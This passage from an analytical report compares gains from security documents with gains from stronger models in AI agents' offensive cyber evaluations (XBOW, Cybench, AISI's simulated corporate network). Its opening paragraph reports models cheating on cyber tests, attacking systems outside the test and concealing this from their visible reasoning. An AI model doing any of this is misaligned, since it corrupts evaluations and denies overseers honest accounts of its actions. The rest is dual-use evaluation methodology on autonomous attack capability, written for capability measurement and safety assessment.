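Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable substitute for the fifth check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models didn't consistently admit to breaking the rules of its cyber tests, and often didn't mention it in their visible reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. These figures cover all kinds of attempts, including attacks on systems outside the test, and AISI's monitor may have missed some.

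A hypothetical example shows why every report should include the last check. An agent solves 80 of 200 tasks without documents and 98 with them, a gain of 9 percentage points. The evaluator finds that the corpus contains text closely matching 20 of the tasks. The agent solved 6 of those without documents and 18 with them. On the other 180 tasks, it solved 74 without documents and 80 with them, so the gain falls to 3.3 points. The evaluator should choose the suspect tasks by a rule written beforehand, such as a threshold for matching text. If reviewers look for leaks only among the tasks solved with documents, they will remove real gains along with false ones.

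## How gains from documents compare with gains from stronger models

Once an evaluator has ruled out leaked answers, the natural comparison for the remaining gain from documents is the gain from a better model on the same kind of task. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, measured that gain on the 104 XBOW web-hacking challenges, using an ordinary coding agent with no retrieval system and no security features.

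### One plain agent, three models

The researchers first compared three general command-line programming assistants, all running GPT-5. OpenAI's Codex solved 70 challenges in each of two passes, while OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46. The researchers kept Codex and its default prompt, planted a new random flag in every target, and then changed the model.

| Model | Spending cap per challenge | Solved in each pass | Average pass@1 | Solved in at least one pass |
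|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $0.75 | 70 and 70 | 67.3% | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.50 | 84 and 82 | 79.8% | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | 96 and 96 | 92.3% | 99 |

GPT-5.5 scored 25 percentage points higher than GPT-5 (unpaired 95% interval about +15 to +35), with 76% fewer failures. It did better in all 12 categories of flaw that the paper lists, so the gain doesn't come from just one type of challenge.

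The table shows the same result for both GPT-5 passes, but the model solved only 59 challenges in both. It solved another 22 in one pass but not the other. With that much variation, a test that ran this benchmark once with documents and once without could show a difference of about nine points in either direction even if the documents had no effect. Most of the gains from write-ups and guides described earlier are smaller than that.

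Dhakal and colleagues also tried adding security-specific instructions. The average fell from 67.3% to 58.7% with the instructions in the task prompt and to 61.5% with them in the system prompt, and both versions cost more. Variation between runs could explain the smaller drop but probably not the larger one. Such a prompt resembles a short method document that the model must always read, so general advice may not help a model of this strength. A searchable corpus might do less harm, because an agent can ignore it.

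The spending cap rose with each model, which exaggerates the effect of the model itself. When the researchers counted only successes that cost no more than the lowest cap, GPT-5.5 still had 89. They don't make clear whether that number covers one pass or both. GPT-5.5 solved 19 more challenges than GPT-5 if it covers one pass, but only 8 more if it covers both, since GPT-5 solved 81 over two passes. GPT-5.5 used 103 million tokens over its two passes, compared with 184 million for GPT-5, so its advantage did not come from working longer.

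The challenges are public, so a newer model may have trained on more discussion of them, even if the flags are random. A newer OpenAI model may also work better with OpenAI's own agent, and some of the gain may come from that match. The baseline had no retrieval system, but the released data can't show every network address the agents contacted, so they may still have looked things up online.

### What specialised systems add

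The same study estimates how much a purpose-built security system adds to a plain agent. For each system, it subtracts the plain agent's average score with the closest matching model from the system's published score:

residual = published score of the specialised system − average pass@1 of plain Codex

MAPTA, which divides the work among a coordinator, agents that act in a sandbox and a validator, scored 76.9% with GPT-5 and has a residual of 9.6 points. PentestGPT v2 scored 85.0% with GPT-5.2 and has a residual of 5.2 points.

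Neither figure measures the effect of retrieval. Dhakal and colleagues list a knowledge base among the parts of PentestGPT v2, but the system also has the planning and memory features described earlier. If none of the other parts lowered its score, retrieval could account for at most 5.2 points. MAPTA has the larger residual, but Dhakal and colleagues don't list retrieval among its features in their comparison.

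The residuals are also uncertain. The researchers did not run either specialised system, and they had to repair about 40 of the targets, so the published scores come from slightly different copies of the benchmark than the one they used. Budgets and reasoning effort also differed. Even without those problems, the unpaired intervals run from about −2 to +22 points for MAPTA and −5 to +15 for PentestGPT v2.

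The number of attempts affects scores as much as the system's design does. With two attempts per task (pass@2), plain Codex scored 77.9% with GPT-5 and 88.5% with GPT-5.2, slightly above both published scores. Deng and colleagues, who built PentestGPT v2, took the best of three trials when they compared older systems on XBOW. If they scored their own system the same way, the extra trials could explain some or all of its residual.

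The study did not test plain Codex with only a corpus added. That condition would isolate the effect of retrieval, and running it with the three models already tested would show whether that effect changes as models improve.

### Size, release and reasoning training

"A stronger model" can mean a larger one, a newer one, or one that has learned to reason at length before it acts. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 may combine all three, and OpenAI doesn't publish enough detail to separate them. Comparing open-weight models can roughly separate them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports results for many of these models on the 40 Cybench challenges, with one run per challenge.

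| What changed | Models | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Llama 3.1: 8B, 70B, 405B | 0, 1, 1 |
| Size | Qwen 2.5: 7B, 32B, 72B | 0, 1, 3 |
| Release, same size | Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B | 1 to 3 |
| Reasoning switched on | Qwen3 8B | 0 to 2 |
| Reasoning switched on | Qwen3 32B | 2 to 7 |
| Reasoning switched on | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 to 9 |
| Reasoning training | Qwen 2.5 32B to QwQ 32B | 1 to 4 |

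Model size alone made little difference. The largest Llama model solved no more challenges than one with a sixth of its parameters, although nearly all these models scored too low to compare them reliably. Across the four reasoning comparisons, the total number of solved challenges rose from 11 to 22. No single pair is conclusive, since even the largest gain, five challenges for Qwen3 32B, gives p ≈ 0.06 at best on a paired test.

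In the same study, turning on reasoning left Qwen3 8B's scores on four sets of security questions roughly the same or lower, yet the model solved two challenges instead of none. This supports the view that applying knowledge is a separate obstacle from acquiring it. However, the agents had unrestricted internet access, so some of the successes could have come from better searching, or even from published solutions.

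Of the model pairs in these studies, QwQ and Qwen 2.5 32B come closest to differing only in reasoning training. They share a foundation model, but their later training used different data and methods. Each of the other three pairs is one model tested with reasoning on and off. These comparisons show the effect of reasoning during the task, but not how the model would have performed if it had never learned to reason.

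*CyberGym* includes a much larger test of reasoning effort, in which Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on 300 of the benchmark's tasks. The model reproduced 7.7% of the flaws with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. Both settings had the same limit on actions, but the high setting allowed more tokens. Three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4, gained only modestly. Special training for software repair did not carry over to reproducing flaws. Three models trained that way for the same scaffold reproduced at most 2.0% of the flaws in the full benchmark.

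A newer result suggests that the benefit of reasoning depends on what the agent can observe. *SWE-Test* (2026) tested GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, on finding vulnerabilities at different levels of reasoning effort, with 60 trials at each level.

| Reasoning effort | Without feedback from the environment | With feedback | Gain from feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.7% | 25.0% | +18.3 points |
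| Medium | 3.3% | 28.3% | +25.0 |
| High | 18.3% | 38.3% | +20.0 |

Feedback added more than raising effort from low to high, which gained 11.7 points without feedback and 13.3 with it. Feedback reports what happened to the agent's own attempt, so it isn't a document. But it is an alternative source of information, and an agent that can test its guesses may have less need for a manual.

Two security models built on the same base also allow a comparison, but researchers have tested them only on knowledge and analysis, not on carrying out attacks. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a reasoning model with an earlier model trained to answer directly. The reasoning model scored higher at extracting attack techniques from text (49.1 versus 35.8) and at classifying recent vulnerabilities (70.4% versus 61.6%), but slightly lower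 on two tests of general security knowledge. The gains again appear where the model must work something out. However, over a quarter of the examples in the reasoning model's first training stage concerned security, so it was also trained on new content.

None of these studies compares a closed 2026 model with a version of it trained without reasoning. The effect of reasoning training on these models' attacks is therefore unknown, even where an evaluator can vary their reasoning effort.

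### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Short web challenges may be a poor guide to how much a better model helps with a long attack. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines across four subnetworks. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as taking data from a protected internal database, which requires the agent to steal credentials, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar programs work.

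| Model | Full attacks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not stated |

The results for Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), and the other two from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Chance could easily explain the difference between three completed attacks and six (p ≈ 0.37), but the difference between none and six is much harder to explain by chance (p ≈ 0.01). No model had completed the second range, which is set around industrial equipment, until the newer version of Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts.

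Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. Models were still making progress near that limit, and AISI reports that recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so a test with a small budget would understate the difference between old and new models. The range has no active defenders and there is no penalty for setting off alarms, so the scores don't measure how the models would do against a well-defended company.

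AISI did not compare results on the range with and without a document collection. Documents may help less on the range than in a short challenge, given the planning and memory failures that Deng and colleagues found in longer attacks.

A stronger model can also improve on average without improving at every skill. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, reports a sharp overall rise in offensive capability. On Irregular's measure of evasion, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, and the company observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A specialised document might still help with a skill that has not improved.

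### Putting both gains on one scale

Percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, proposed compute-equivalent gain as a common unit. It expresses an improvement as the amount of extra training computation that would have raised the score equally. If a model trained with compute C scores S(C, D) with documents, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor that satisfies:

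S(CEG × C, none) = S(C, D)

Suppose, for example, that ten times as much training compute raises a family of models by 20 points on some set of tasks, and that documents raise one of those models by 5 points. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the documents are worth:

CEG = 10^(5/20) ≈ 1.8

The documents then raise the score as much as training the model with 1.8 times the compute would. On a harder benchmark, where ten times the compute adds only 5 points, a 5-point gain from documents would be equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute. The measure is appealing because it accounts for how hard it is to gain a point on each test.

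Calculating a compute-equivalent gain requires several models that differ only in training compute and whose scores rise smoothly with it. The Cybench results for Llama 3.1 don't meet the second condition, because the model solved one challenge at both 70 and 405 billion parameters. If documents helped the smaller version solve one more, no model in that family would match it, and the gain could not be calculated.

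Developers of closed models released in 2026 don't disclose how much compute they used, so C is unknown. Outside estimates of C would only partly solve this, because a new release may also have better data and more reasoning training. Anyone who drew a curve through GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 would attribute the effects of all those improvements to compute.

An evaluator can still measure gains from documents in units that outsiders can observe, such as the cost of another attempt. With GPT-5, a second pass of plain Codex cost about $28 more and raised coverage from 70 challenges to 81, or by 10.6 percentage points. A corpus that adds 5 points is therefore worth less than a rerun to someone who can retry freely. The token budget is another such unit. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its shorter cyber tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more.

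The gain from documents could also be measured in time. On the 32-step range, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. If documents let an earlier open-weight model get as far as Opus 4.5, the gain would equal about half a year of waiting for a stronger open-weight model. Nobody has run that test, but unlike compute-equivalent gain, it doesn't require information that developers keep secret.

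### Document gains and model gains on the same tasks

The table below compares the two kinds of gain where a study or benchmark allows it. Gains are in percentage points. Each row has its own tasks and scoring, so gains can be compared only within a row.

| Tasks, agent and starting model | Gain from documents | Gain from another model | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW, PentestGPT with GPT-4o (Deng and colleagues) | Tool documentation: +11 | GPT-5: +15 | Researchers supplied documents they knew were missing |
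| XBOW, plain Codex with GPT-5 (Dhakal and colleagues) | Not measured | GPT-5.5: +25 | The spending cap rose too |
| NYU CTF Bench, D-CIPHER with GPT-4o (Shao and colleagues) | Write-ups: +1.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: +8.5 | One run per condition |
| WestWild, VulnBot with Llama 3.1 405B (Kong and colleagues) | Guides: +43 | DeepSeek-V3: +14 | One machine, and the corpus may have held a walkthrough |
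| CyberGym, OpenHands with GPT-4.1 (Wang and colleagues) | Short description of the flaw: +5.9 | Claude Sonnet 4: +8.5 | Both models had the description in the second comparison |
| 70 web systems, HexStrike-AI with GPT-5 (Yu and colleagues) | Exploit templates: +22.9 | Gemini 3 Pro: +7.1 | Every agent received the flaw's identifier |

The first row is the most useful because both gains come from the same agent on the same challenges. The comparison depends on the documentation test having used GPT-4o, which the matching 27% baseline suggests. The 4-point difference between the gains could easily be noise, so the row shows only that the right manual and a much newer model helped this old agent by similar amounts.

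Write-ups added much less than changing the model did, though the less reliable WestWild result suggests the opposite. Exploit templates added about three times as much as changing the model. The templates were probably specific to their targets, so they gave the agent information that even a much better model might have had to discover for itself.

The gains in the model column depend heavily on which two models the researchers tested. In D-CIPHER, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 raised the score by only 3 points, and replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer 3.7 lowered it by 1.5. A document gain can therefore look larger or smaller than the model gain depending on which successor model the comparison uses.

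Cost and access also affect which gain matters to an attacker. A full pass of plain Codex cost about $28 with GPT-5 and $70 with GPT-5.5, or roughly $0.40 and $0.72 per challenge solved. Public security documents are mostly free, though reading them uses tokens. Someone limited to open-weight models can't switch to the best closed one, so documents may be the only improvement available. For anyone who can use the newer model, documents matter to the extent that they improve that model's results.

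### Which models gain most from documents?

If documents mainly supply missing facts, weaker models should gain most. The clearest support comes from an ordinary programming test, the Ivy test by Chen and colleagues. The model that started highest gained 28.6 points from documentation without examples, while the other three gained between 33.8 and 39.1. All four finished fairly close together, as they would if the weaker models had lacked more facts and the documents had supplied them.

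There are weaker signs of the same pattern in security. In *BountyBench*, without information, GPT-4.1 did worse than o3, but it gained more from the full report, though the scaffolds differed. Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, compared older penetration-testing agents and found that PenHeal, which used retrieval, wrote commands with more consistent syntax. PenHeal also had a component that guided its commands, so retrieval may not explain the difference. The poor results from security prompts with GPT-5 also fit this pattern, since a model gains little from general advice it already knows.

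The opposing view is that a document helps only a model that can act on it. Several earlier results fit this view. CVE descriptions helped GPT-4 but none of the nine weaker models tested alongside it, and threat-intelligence pages helped three larger models but not Llama 3.2 1B. The stronger model also gained more in the *SkillsBench* pair and in xOffense's test on WestWild.

The reasoning test in *CyberGym* also supports this side. *CyberGym* gave every agent a description of the flaw, and GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% with minimal reasoning to 22.0% with high reasoning, so more reasoning made the same text far more useful. In the simple model used earlier, document uplift equals E × (1 − F), where E is the chance of exploiting a flaw the agent knows about and F is the chance of finding it unaided. The uplift is therefore at most 7.7 points with minimal reasoning, and it is larger than that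 with high reasoning unless the agent could find more than 65% of the flaws unaided. GPT-4.1's scores with and without descriptions imply an F of about 37%.

The differences between models in CRAKEN were too small to settle the matter.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because F and E should both rise as models improve. Three invented models show what happens to their product:

| Model | Finds or already knows what it needs (F) | Can act on it (E) | Gain from the document |
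|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 10% | 9 points |
| Middling | 30% | 60% | 42 points |
| Strong | 90% | 95% | 9.5 points |

If weak models can't use a document and strong models hardly need it, the model that gains most is one that can follow the text but has not yet learned its contents. Which model that is depends on the task. GPT-5.5 fails only 8 XBOW challenges per pass, so no document could raise its score there by more than 7.7 points, but it might gain a good deal on a harder test.

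The gain also depends on the kind of document. Training on old public guides raises F, which makes those guides less useful to search. For newly disclosed flaws or private manuals, F rises only if the model gets better at working out the fact from the target. If that ability improves more slowly than the ability to exploit a known flaw, stronger models will gain increasingly more from new or private documents and less from old public ones.

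An evaluator could test this by giving several generations of models the same two collections, one of guides published before every model's training cutoff and one of descriptions published after every cutoff. The tasks would need to be hard enough that the newest model fails about half of them without documents. If the gain from the old guides shrinks with each new model while the gain from the new descriptions grows, a single figure for document uplift will soon be out of date, and the evaluator will have to measure both gains again for every new model.
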